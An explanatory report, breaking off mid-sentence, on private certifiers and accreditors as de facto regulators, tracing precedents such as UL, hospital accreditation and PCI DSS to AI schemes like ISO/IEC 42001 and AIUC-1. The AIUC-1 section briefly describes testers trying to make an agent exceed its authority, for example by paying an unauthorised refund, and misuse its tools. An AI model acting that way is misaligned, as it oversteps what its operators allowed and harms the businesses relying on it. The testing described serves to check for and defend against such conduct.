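# Private certifiers and accreditors as de facto AI regulators, and what holds them accountable

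## What do certifiers and accreditors do, and when does one amount to a regulator?

A certifier is an independent body that examines a product, firm or process against written requirements and vouches for the result. An accreditor examines certifiers and vouches for their competence and impartiality. Most certifiers are private, and so are many accreditors. Buyers, insurers and governments rely on both because they can rarely inspect every supplier themselves. In some trades they rely on them so heavily that a firm cannot sell without the right certificate. A private body that refuses the certificate then does roughly what a government office does when it refuses a permit, though no legislature assigned it that role.

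Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to pay private auditors to certify how they manage it, and some American states have written private verifiers into their laws on the most capable systems. "Verifier" covers certifiers, auditors and other independent organisations that check AI firms.

### The roles and the words

A standard setter writes the requirements. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which issues no certificates and lets nobody use its logo to advertise one. When a company calls itself "ISO certified", a separate certifier has examined it against an ISO standard. The certifier puts its own name on the certificate and is responsible for it, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. An accreditor may in turn check the certifier, and accreditors check one another through an international association.

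Everyday speech and official documents both confuse these roles. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, uses "accreditation" both for judging a product and for judging the competence of the judge. British law also uses the term loosely. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require some online services to use "accredited" technology for detecting terrorist and child-abuse material, meaning technology that Ofcom, or a person Ofcom approves, has found accurate enough. People in the trade would call that person a certifier. One organisation can also hold more than one role. PUBLIC reviewed 11 schemes, including an audit of AI systems in which ForHumanity appears as both standards body and accreditation body.

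The documents differ too. A certificate records a certifier's judgement that a firm met the standard. An attestation, to auditors, is a signed opinion on claims that a firm makes about itself. The common example is the SOC 2 report, which software companies show to customers as evidence of their security controls. Customers have to read it to learn what the auditor found. (EU law uses the word "attestation" more broadly and defines accreditation itself as one.) A seal is a mark for display, and it may not involve an outside examiner. The manufacturer affixes the CE marking to European goods, for example, and by doing so takes responsibility for their conformity. Registration ordinarily puts a name on a list, often with no judgement of quality, but American certifiers of management systems used to call themselves registrars, and the main American accreditor began in 1989 as the Registrar Accreditation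 Board. A licence is a public authority's permission to do something that would be unlawful without it.

### One chain, link by link

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. Its requirements cover how a firm handles AI, including who is responsible, how the firm assesses risks and what it does when something goes wrong. They do not set a level of performance for any AI model. According to CEPA, a think tank, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud are among the firms that hold the certificate.

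An AI company that wants a certificate signs a contract with a certifier, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), and pays the fee. Auditors examine the company's records and practices, the certifier decides whether to grant the certificate, and the auditors return later for surveillance and recertification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), known in the trade as ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the rules for this process and applies to certifiers of every kind of management system.

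The standard states that a certifier's revenue comes from the client it judges and that this is "a potential threat to impartiality". Other threats it lists are auditing a system that one helped to design, growing too familiar with a client, and intimidation, such as a threat to replace the certifier. The standard still allows clients to pay certifiers, but it requires a certifier to identify each threat, document how it removes or reduces it, consult interested parties, and turn down the work where the threat is unacceptable, as when a wholly owned subsidiary asks its parent for a certificate. The passage on fees is among the standard's "principles", which the standard expressly separates from the requirements that an accreditor can audit.

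Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an audit does not guarantee full conformity, because auditors check only a sample. The client is responsible for conforming. Whether firms with ISO certificates behave better is a separate, empirical question.

In July 2025 the joint committee added rules for auditors of AI management in particular: ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42006. The ISO/IEC final draft, from January of that year, gives a good idea of what they involve:

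- A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection".
- The audit team must know the client's technical field, for example image recognition or fraud detection. Several people may pool the necessary knowledge.
- The certifier needs insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. The cover concerns breaches of organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001. Product liability falls outside it.

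A certifier shows that it follows these rules by applying to an accreditor, which it pays. Britain's accreditor is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) runs one of the largest programmes in the United States. Accreditors study a certifier's methods and staff and watch it audit real clients. During its pilot programme for ISO/IEC 42001, UKAS observed audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI was the first certifier to pass. BSI (2025) announced the UKAS accreditation in November 2025, in addition to one from the Dutch accreditor, and BSI (2026) announced ANAB's the following March. UKAS now handles applications as routine work, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

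In America, the first certifiers applied for accreditation before the international standard for their work was finished. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for certifiers, but ANSI says ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, eighteen months before the joint committee published that standard.

One organisation can also hold several of these roles, either directly or through a body it owns. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat of the subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42006, and it owns ANAB, which accredits certifiers against that standard. BSI publishes British standards and sells certification. When it published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* quoted BSI's digital director on the risk of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. The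 warning may well be right, but BSI sells the accredited service that such a rule favours. These ties don't prove that anyone made a biased decision, but a reader judging how independent two of these bodies are needs to know who owns them.

Accreditors evaluate one another, since no higher body accredits them. Until recently they did so through two associations, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for accreditors of certifiers and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for accreditors of laboratories. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced both on 1 January 2026. It admitted 156 accreditation bodies in 2025, according to ENAC, the Spanish accreditor. Teams of peers test each accreditor against the standard ISO/IEC 17011 and accompany its assessors on some visits. An accreditor that passes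 can join an arrangement whose members must recognise certificates from one another's certifiers, as ANAB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. A certificate that BSI issues under British accreditation should therefore also carry weight with an American buyer who has never heard of UKAS.

The AI company pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditor; ANAB relies on its fees for income. The accreditor can suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the company's certificate. Either body risks losing a paying customer when it imposes these penalties. An accreditor cannot cancel a company's certificate itself, because that decision belongs to the certifier, and ISO does not issue certificates. A certifier that loses its accreditation may stay in business, because accreditation is generally voluntary; ISO advises buyers that a certifier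 without it is not necessarily disreputable. The certifier does lose the accreditor's symbol and the international recognition that comes with it, and how much this harms it depends on how much buyers value them.

### One accreditor per country, or several

Whether an accreditor amounts to a regulator also depends on whether certifiers can find another one. In Europe they usually cannot. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), each member state appoints a single national accreditor, which operates without profit and exercises public authority. The rule covers both voluntary and compulsory certificates. The accreditor may not sell certification or advice, own shares in a certifier, or compete with other national accreditors. A certifier must apply in the country where it is established and may go abroad only in narrow cases,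 such as when the home accreditor does not cover the activity.

The accreditor accepts supervision in exchange for this monopoly. The state must monitor it at regular intervals, correct it when it falls short and provide a way to appeal against its decisions. The accreditor must publish audited accounts, and the results of its peer evaluation are public. Britain's version of *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* still forbids the national accreditor from competing with the bodies it accredits.

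The United States has no single national accreditor. The directory *U.S. Accreditation Bodies* lists five American members of the former IAF, including ANAB, and several offer accreditation to the same kinds of certifier. ANAB is a limited liability company under Wisconsin law. For its authority, it cites a 1995 statute and a White House circular, which favour private standards and assessment over government ones in general but do not appoint ANAB. Federal agencies still rely on it. ANAB's *National Recognition* lists its accreditation of certifiers that audit foreign food producers against the Food and Drug Administration's safety standards, and of laboratories that test bunk beds for the General Services Administration.

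A European accreditor has more power over certifiers than an American one does, because they cannot apply to another, and it answers to a state for how it uses that power. An American certifier that ANAB turns down can try a rival accreditor. This choice protects certifiers from an arbitrary accreditor, but it may also give each accreditor a commercial reason not to be the strictest.

### Three tests for a de facto regulator

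A de facto regulator is a private body whose refusal shuts a firm out of a market or a legal benefit, although no law directly gave it that power. To recognise one, it helps to ask whether a firm can do without the certificate, who writes the rule, and who can overrule or remove the body.

| | Can one do without it? | Who writes the rule? | Who can overrule or remove the body? |
|---|---|---|---|
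| Medal from a private wine competition | Yes. Wine without medals sells every day | The organisers | In practice only the organisers, and little hangs on it |
| UL safety mark on an electrical product | In law often yes; in American practice a product usually needs this mark or a rival's | Mostly a standards organisation affiliated with UL | In part the federal workplace-safety agency, which can revoke its recognition of UL as a testing laboratory |
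| State licence to practise medicine | No. Practising without one is an offence | The legislature and the board it created | The courts and the legislature |

The wine judges have only influence. The medical board is legally a regulator, so "de facto" adds nothing. UL, the instructive case, grew out of electrical testing for fire insurers in the 1890s. No general federal law requires its mark on a household toaster, but retailers and local electrical inspectors expect a mark from a recognised laboratory, and federal rules require one for much of the electrical equipment in workplaces. A manufacturer who dislikes UL can go to a competitor such as Intertek, but the competitor will often test the product against a UL standard. Manufacturers can therefore replace a certifier much more easily than they can avoid the standard setter. An inquiry that looked only at certifiers would miss a good part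 of the power, which standard setters hold.

The first test matters most, because a certifier is not a regulator unless firms depend on it. It has to be applied to all acceptable certifiers together as well as to each one, since a firm that can choose between ten certifiers may still need a certificate from one of them. The second test shows how much discretion the body has. A body that applies rules written by someone else can still be lax or harsh, but it cannot easily add a new requirement. By these measures, an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier is still closer to the wine judge than to the medical board, because firms can and do sell AI without the certificate.

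The third test is about accountability, which means a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. A certifier that publishes its methods is transparent, but it isn't accountable if no one can impose consequences on it. Losing a client is a consequence, but it doesn't make a certifier accountable if the certifier owes no one an explanation.

In the ISO/IEC 42001 chain, an accredited certifier is accountable to its accreditor, which can withdraw the accreditation. It also answers to its client, which wants to pass and can take the next contract elsewhere. People who rely on the certificate, such as the AI company's customers, are in a weaker position. They can complain, but ISO sends them first to the certifier that issued the certificate. If that fails, ISO offers to help the parties talk but doesn't guarantee a resolution. The European Union requires accreditors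 to have a procedure for complaints against the certifiers they oversee, but the accreditor still decides whether to act. ANAB, an accreditor, names no public body that supervises it. It describes being evaluated by a team from other accreditors, which must in time pass the same evaluation themselves.

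## How does a voluntary certificate become one that firms cannot do without?

Firms can sell AI without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Many certificates that firms now treat as unavoidable were once just as optional, and most became unavoidable without a law requiring them. Instead, a large buyer, an insurer, a government agency or someone else with power over a firm's income began to ask for them. Who asks, and why, affects how easily a firm can refuse and who could later remove the requirement.

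### Large buyers write it into contracts

A shop that takes payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of security requirements for firms that handle card data. The big card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, merged their separate security programmes into its first version in 2004. Two years later they founded a council to maintain it and to approve outside assessors. The council has no power over shops. The networks do, and they use it through the banks:

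1. A network's rules oblige every bank that processes card payments to make sure its merchants comply.
2. The bank writes the same duty into its contract with the merchant.
3. The largest merchants, with more than six million transactions a year on one network, undergo a full assessment annually. Most small ones fill in a questionnaire about themselves.
4. If a merchant falls short, the network can charge the bank a penalty, which the bank passes on. In the last resort the merchant can no longer take cards.

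Few merchants could survive on cash alone, so few refuse to comply. They need to comply in order to trade, even though compliant firms have still suffered breaches. The arrangement works wherever the card networks operate and needs no statute, though one may follow. In 2009 Nevada ordered businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS, so when the council revises its standard, it also changes what Nevada law requires.

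### Insurers price on it

Fire insurers in the 1890s were covering buildings with electrical wiring they did not know how to judge. They had William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspect the installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, and insurers then paid for the laboratory that became UL. It tested products and published lists of those that passed. Insurers could charge more for a building with unlisted equipment or decline to cover it. Owners and their lenders wanted insurance, so builders chose listed products, and manufacturers missing from the list lost customers who had never read a test report. Cities later adopted the electrical code the insurers had sponsored.

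Insurers have a good reason to want an accurate certifier, because they pay when it is wrong. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a paper from an American non-profit that promotes private verification, cites UL as a precedent for AI. The comparison is weakest for rare disasters. Fires were common enough for insurers to count, but an insurer with few past claims has little basis for offering a discount.

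### Government accepts it as proof: the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission "accredits" American hospitals, so it is a certifier in this report's terms. The American College of Surgeons began judging hospitals against five minimum requirements in 1918, and in 1951 it founded the Joint Commission with associations of hospitals and physicians. According to the National Health Policy Forum's *Hospital Oversight in Medicare*, the Joint Commission already accredited about 60 per cent of the country's hospitals in 1965, when Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

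The government needed many hospitals quickly, so Congress provided that a hospital with Joint Commission accreditation would be "deemed" to meet Medicare's conditions. The Joint Commission's standards became the first version of those conditions. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later pointed out that the 1965 law barred officials from setting conditions stricter than the Joint Commission's. Officials also could not see the Commission's inspection reports.

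A hospital could always ask a state agency to inspect it instead, at public expense. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, therefore still describes accreditation as voluntary, most recently in CMS (2026), a memo to state inspectors. Most hospitals pay for accreditation anyway. In 2005 a three-year cycle cost an average of $6,250 for a small hospital and $26,000 for a large one. Many states accepted accreditation for their own hospital licences, and a hospital needed it to train resident doctors.

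The state route has also become slow for newcomers, because CMS tells state agencies to give a facility's first inspection lower priority than most of their other work if a private body could do it. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives this policy as a likely reason for the growth of accreditation. In 2021, 82 per cent of Medicare's general hospitals relied on accreditation, but only 33 per cent of its "critical access" hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, did so. In an earlier survey, managers of unaccredited rural hospitals overwhelmingly gave cost as their reason for not having it. The same statute can therefore leave a certificate optional for some firms and nearly unavoidable for others.

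Supervision came later and in stages. In 1972 Congress let federal officials set stricter conditions, re-inspect a sample of accredited hospitals and withdraw deemed status from those that failed. Officials still could not put the Joint Commission on probation or remove its authority, although they could do both to other accrediting bodies. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) criticised this limit after examining the re-inspections, and in 2008 Congress revoked the Joint Commission's guaranteed status. CMS (2009) set 15 July 2010 as the end of the transition. Since then the Joint Commission has had to apply for approval like its rivals, and CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025) renewed that approval until July 2030.

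The re-inspections are backchecks: a state team visits within 60 days of the private inspection and looks for serious deficiencies.

| Fiscal year | Hospitals re-inspected | State team found a serious deficiency | Private inspectors had missed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002, Joint Commission only (GAO) | 500 | 157 | 123 |
| 2019, all accrediting bodies (CMS) | 99 | 48 | 42 |
| 2020, to early March, all accrediting bodies (CMS) | 40 | 19 | 18 |

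The deficiencies in the first row amounted to 2 per cent of the roughly 11,000 requirements that the state teams checked. A fault can also arise between two visits, although CMS staff considered that possibility in the cases GAO used. Many findings concern the building and its fire safety, not treatment. CMS warns that a high rate of missed deficiencies does not prove that an accrediting body did poor work. Even so, in seven out of eight cases where state inspectors found a serious fault in 2019, the private inspectors had missed a serious fault. The rows are not strictly comparable, but they do not suggest that ending the Joint Commission's special status made inspections more accurate.

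CMS has since found that some accrediting bodies warned hospitals of coming inspections or sold them advice and mock inspections, and that some hospitals kept their accreditation after Medicare had expelled them. CMS (2026) announced a rule that limits the consulting and requires accrediting bodies with poor scores to publish correction plans. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) sets the rule's start for June 2027. CMS, which used to rely on second inspections, will then measure performance by watching private inspectors at work. Inspectors may take more care when watched, a weakness GAO noted in a Joint Commission pilot in 2004.

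None of this shows whether patients do better in accredited hospitals. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected, using 4.2 million Medicare admissions from 2014 for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. The study adjusted for the patients' illnesses and for hospital size, region and type.

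- Among medical patients, 10.2 per cent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at state-inspected ones (P = 0.03). The researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.0125 because they were testing several outcomes, so they did not count this as a significant difference.
- Among surgical patients, 2.4 per cent died in both groups.
- Readmissions of medical patients were lower at accredited hospitals, at 22.4 against 23.2 per cent, and this difference was significant. Surgical readmissions did not differ.
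- Patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-inspected hospitals.

Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by a rival. The study compares one kind of inspection with another, so it cannot show how hospitals would do without any. The state-inspected hospitals were also smaller and more rural and treated only 4 per cent of the patients, and adjustment may not account for all of these differences. The gap in medical deaths, if real, would be one death in every 250 admissions, which is large enough to matter. The study found no clear benefit, but this does not prove that there is none.

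Pellegrini (2019) objected, in a column for the American College of Surgeons, that 135 of 170 published articles with statistical analysis favoured accreditation or certification. That count treats weak and strong studies alike, and journals may prefer positive results. A more careful systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, also leans towards a benefit. In it, 15 studies found better clinical outcomes, five found no improvement and none found overall harm. But several of the favourable studies compared hospitals that met more of the standards with hospitals that met fewer, which does not test whether accreditation works better than state inspection.

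The choice of accreditor seems to matter little to patient safety. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by its rival DNV, and found no significant difference on 23 of 24 measures. Chance would produce about one significant difference in 24 tests.

### Regulation refers to it

Financial regulators gave a similar role to credit ratings, the grades that private agencies assign to bonds according to the risk of default. In the 1930s American bank regulators began using these ratings to restrict which bonds banks could hold. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds if the ratings came from agencies it recognised. For decades it recognised very few. A company that wanted to sell bonds to regulated investors therefore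 needed a rating from one of these agencies, whatever it thought of their judgement.

The law professor Frank Partnoy called this a "regulatory licence". In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) he argued that rating agencies sell access to legal privileges more than information. His evidence was that the agencies prospered even though their downgrades often came after market prices had fallen. If he is right, a rating agency can be wrong for years without losing customers, because they are buying the privilege.

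Ratings do carry some information. Doron Kliger and Oded Sarig (2000) found that when Moody's split its grades into finer steps in 1982, bond prices moved with the new grades, even though the companies had not changed and the rules took no account of the finer steps. After the financial crisis, Congress told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, but the largest rating agencies kept their dominance, partly because private investment contracts also refer to ratings. A certificate can therefore remain necessary in the market after a government withdraws its endorsement.

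Partnoy's argument fits the hospitals well, because a hospital would have reason to buy accreditation for quick access to Medicare even if accreditation revealed nothing about the quality of its care.

### Courts treat it as evidence of care

In the year Congress created Medicare, the Supreme Court of Illinois decided *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*. A college football player's broken leg had to be amputated after the hospital failed to act on signs that the cast was cutting off his circulation. The court let the jury consider the Joint Commission's standards, along with state regulations and the hospital's own bylaws, as evidence of what a careful hospital would do.

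The risk of a lawsuit can push firms to meet a private standard even when nobody has ordered them to. A lawyer who knows that a jury may see the standard will advise the client to meet it, and a certificate is convenient proof of having done so. Conforming doesn't guarantee a win, because American courts have long held that a whole industry may be careless, most famously in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932 about tugboats without working radios. A legislature can strengthen the incentive with a safe harbour, as Ohio did in 2018 for firms that suffer a data breach, if their security programme conformed to a recognised framework.

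### Whom will the body serve?

Political scientists disagree about where such bodies get their authority, and so about whom they will favour.

In a 2002 article in *Governance*, Benjamin Cashore studied forest certification, in which retailers ask for timber from certified forests. No state orders forest owners to join, so the scheme has to persuade them, buyers and environmental groups that it deserves support. Cashore traced its authority to that market. It follows that a certifier will serve whoever could hurt it most by withdrawing support. Its rules will stay strict if retailers fear campaigners and soften if it mainly needs more members. For PCI DSS, the card networks matter most. The rules protect them and the banks from fraud, and merchants bear much of the cost.

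*The New Global Rulers* (Büthe and Mattli, 2011) examines who wins when private bodies write international rules, drawing on surveys of firms about ISO, the IEC and the body that sets international accounting standards. Experts from many countries can formally take part, but the advantage went to firms whose national organisations told them about drafts early and argued for a single position. European firms often had this advantage in product standards, because American standard setting is split among many competing organisations. The book's theory predicts that a private body will serve well-organised insiders, while latecomers pay to adapt. The Joint Commission's founders were insiders of this kind. All were associations of doctors or hospitals, and no patients' organisation was among them.

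Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal (2017) describe a chain of regulator, intermediary and target, here CMS, the Joint Commission and the hospitals. A regulator uses an intermediary because it lacks staff or expertise. The intermediary has interests too, and whom it serves depends on who chooses it, pays it and can dismiss it. As this would predict, the Joint Commission moved somewhat closer to the government after 2008. To win its renewal in 2025, for example, it changed how its inspectors check fire barriers. But hospitals still pay its fees, and CMS would struggle to dismiss it because nobody else could take over its work. In 2021 it covered 2,922 of the roughly 3,500 general hospitals with deemed status, and state agencies were already putting off first inspections.

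### The case for private authority, and the missing vote

Defenders of private bodies point to their speed, expertise and reach. The history of hospital standards supports the claim about speed. Medicare's own conditions for hospitals went 20 years without significant change, and a full revision proposed in 1997 never took effect, while the Joint Commission moved from checking whether a hospital had the right staff and policies to checking how it treated patients. Private bodies can also hire specialists whom a legislature lacks, and they can work across borders. The Joint Commission's international branch had accredited more than 1,000 organisations in over 60 countries by 2018.

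*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Ball, a fellow at Fathom, proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies. Developers that chose to submit to one would gain protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their systems. Some state legislators have since taken up this idea in part. Ball argues that the system would have to compete with the status quo because joining is voluntary.

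The objection is that nobody voted for these bodies. In 2004 Maryland's health secretary, Nelson Sabatini, complained that governments had handed their authority to private organisations with "uncomfortably close ties to the industry they survey". The problem also arises when a private body is strict. During the 2025 review a commenter asked CMS to stop the Joint Commission from demanding more than the fire code does, such as latches on the doors of rooms that hold flammable materials. CMS answered that the Joint Commission may exceed the federal minimum. The latches may be a good idea, but a hospital that relies on the Joint Commission has to fit them even though no elected body decided on them.

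Voluntary entry answers this objection only to the extent that firms have a real alternative. Hospitals can, in principle, choose state inspection instead, but shops that take cards have no alternative. The patients and cardholders whom the rules are supposed to protect never opted in. The speed of private bodies also doesn't help if their supervisors are slow. For example, CMS proposed its limits on consulting in February 2024, but they will not apply until June 2027.

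### Signs that a scheme is no longer optional

Wide adoption alone is weak evidence that firms cannot do without a certificate, because most American hospitals had accreditation before Medicare made it valuable. A better sign is what happens to a firm that lacks the certificate or wants to give it up.

- Contracts, tenders, insurance forms or statutes name the certificate and accept no equivalent.
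- An alternative exists but is slower or dearer, like a state inspection for a new health facility.
- Firms that dislike the requirements ask the government to restrain the body, as the commenter on door latches did, when they could simply leave.
- Few leave. The Joint Commission reported 59 withdrawals in 2021 among its 2,922 hospitals, and some of those may have closed or changed to a rival.
- Losing the certificate costs a firm income or legal protection, and not only prestige.

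Health care organisations could still do without AI accreditation at the end of 2025. URAC, an American body that has accredited health organisations for 35 years, opened an AI programme that September, and Fierce Healthcare reported that about ten organisations had signed contracts. Its chief executive, Shawn Griffin, described a stalemate in which organisations are unlikely to seek accreditation that regulators do not require, and regulators are unlikely to require it while few organisations have it. Even so, more than 20 states had approached URAC to learn about the programme and to consider options including laws that would promote it. Through the Affordable Care Act, Congress has already made accreditation by a recognised body a condition of selling a health plan on the public exchanges.

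## Who certifies AI companies and systems now?

URAC's chief executive described a stalemate in health care in which firms and regulators each wait for the other to act. Most private AI schemes face the same problem. Several were running by late 2026. They examine different things, from a company's paperwork to the behaviour of a single product, and their owners answer to different people.

### ISO/IEC 42001: a company's procedures

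ISO/IEC 42001 has the most conventional structure and the best-known holders. A certifier first reviews the design and documentation of a company's management system, then examines how that system works in practice, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains. The certificate lasts three years, subject to annual checks.

The American accreditor ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an auditing firm that received its own accreditation the following May. The first went to Schellman (2026), a Florida firm that also writes SOC 2 reports and assesses payment-card security. UKAS granted its first about fourteen months after ANAB did.

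Among frontier developers, Anthropic announced a certificate from Schellman in January 2025, and OpenAI also holds a certificate. A buyer needs to know what a certificate covers as well as who holds it. When Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, it listed four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Google's certificate belongs to Google Cloud, which sells computing services, so it does not by itself show how Google DeepMind trains or tests a model. Because the standard covers procedures, even a certificate for an entire frontier developer would not show whether that developer's newest model can help someone build a weapon.

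### AIUC-1: the behaviour of one agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that certifies AI agents, which are systems that use software tools with some independence. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). By September 2026 it had raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

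AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, changes every quarter. AIUC sent the July 2026 version to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. That version has 51 requirements, some optional, on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Five of them require outside tests at least every three months. These tests check for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, risks the customer has defined, invented facts and misuse of tools.

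AIUC illustrates the method with an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The vendor has to show that the agent can use only approved tools, has transaction limits and records each tool use. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The report sets out the pass mark, the failures, the fixes and the retest. The bank deploying the agent still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

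Certification takes four steps, which Schellman and AIUC describe in much the same way:

1. AIUC looks for gaps between the agent and the standard, and its staff help the vendor to close them.
2. AIUC attacks the agent with scenarios based on real incidents.
3. An outside auditor, whom the vendor chooses, examines evidence of the vendor's controls and reports on it.
4. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate, which lasts 12 months. It repeats the technical tests each quarter, and the auditor returns after a year.

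The vendor pays for AIUC-1 certification. There is no list price, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. The cost depends on the size of the deployment, the auditor and the number of gaps. Mindgard also found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, so a buyer cannot tell how long a certificate stays valid after a failure.

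Holders of the AIUC-1 certificate include ElevenLabs, whose voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors (Fieldguide, 2026). KPMG obtained the certificate in August, after more than 900 tests, for an agent that interviews its own staff to record what they know (KPMG, 2026). BlackLine, which makes accounting software, followed in November (Bramwell, 2026). All four announced that they were the first in their category, which suggests that the certificate is still chiefly a way to stand out from competitors. The number of tests does not show how hard they were. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that certification is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk.

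None of these four companies is a frontier developer, and the standard would reveal little about one. It applies to agents in use, whereas many of the most serious concerns about frontier developers involve how they train models, guard them against theft and use them internally before release. AIUC-1 has a requirement on catastrophic misuse, including chemical and biological weapons, but the requirement is to "implement or document" guardrails. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to check what testing supports such requirements, because documents alone can satisfy some of them. His *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is the most useful independent review of the scheme.

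### One company in several roles

Schellman calls itself an "authorized auditor" for AIUC-1, and the authorisation comes from AIUC, which no independent accreditor oversees. Sensiba has provisional approval as an AIUC-1 auditor, and BSI also audits for the scheme. All three firms are accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and Schellman's accreditation to certify companies against that standard comes from ANAB. Some websites wrongly state that ANAB also accredits AIUC-1 auditors, an easy mistake to make because Schellman's announcement mentions both ANAB and AIUC. For instance, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* calls Schellman the first "ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor".

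AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. It also helps vendors prepare for the tests. ISO/IEC 42006 bans certifiers from consulting for their ISO/IEC 42001 clients in this way, but the ban does not apply to AIUC-1. Schellman says that it assesses but does not advise, which protects the independence of the audit. However, AIUC makes the final decision, and it may have helped to design the controls it is judging.

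Security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit rating, where companies that issue bonds pay for their own grades. He adds that the vendor chooses which agent to submit, and that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". (AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026.) A vendor could get a cautious version of its product certified and sell customers one with more tools attached. Zeltser advises buyers to check which models, tools and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

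AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if certified agents cause harm. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist), which two of the founders wrote with a consultant to the company, makes the broader case. It recalls how Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia rewarded safe building and punished recklessness. An insurer has the tools that fire insurers used with UL, and it can also refuse to pay when a client breaks the terms. On this view, an insurer would catch problems that an ordinary certifier has little reason to look for.

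How far this applies to AIUC depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the prices and earns commission, while a licensed partner issues the policies and pays the claims. Press reports have named Beazley as one such partner. Part of AIUC's commission may depend on the size of the losses. If so, AIUC has an incentive to be accurate, but a weaker one than the fire insurers behind UL had, because they paid for the burnt buildings themselves. If a vendor buys only the certificate, AIUC gains a customer without any insured losses.

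A second difficulty affects all insurers. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, notes the sceptics' view that insurance by default leads to moral hazard, meaning that people who have cover take less care. Premiums and inspections can offset this, but only if the insurer can recognise careful behaviour, and the record of losses from AI agents is short. The founders' argument is plausible for common, modest harms such as wrong refunds and leaked customer data, but confirming it would take years of claims.

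AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance and that certificates should never replace a bank's own judgement. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". Its own scheme has this weakness, because one company designs and runs the recurring tests for every certified agent.

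### AEF-1 and AVERI: rules for the evaluators

Frontier developers let outside groups test some models before release, but the developers largely set the terms, including what the testers see, how long they have and what they may publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, wrote AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' work that sets minimum conditions on independence, access and transparency. A developer cannot earn an AEF-1 certificate for a model.

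One founding member of the forum is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank whose staff helped to write AEF-1. In *The Launch of AVERI*, co-founder Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would settle, for example, when auditors may see how a company trained a model. AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not intend to make a business of auditing. Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that existing accounting and testing firms or new start-ups could do the audits.

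AVERI's main proposal so far is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set it out as follows:

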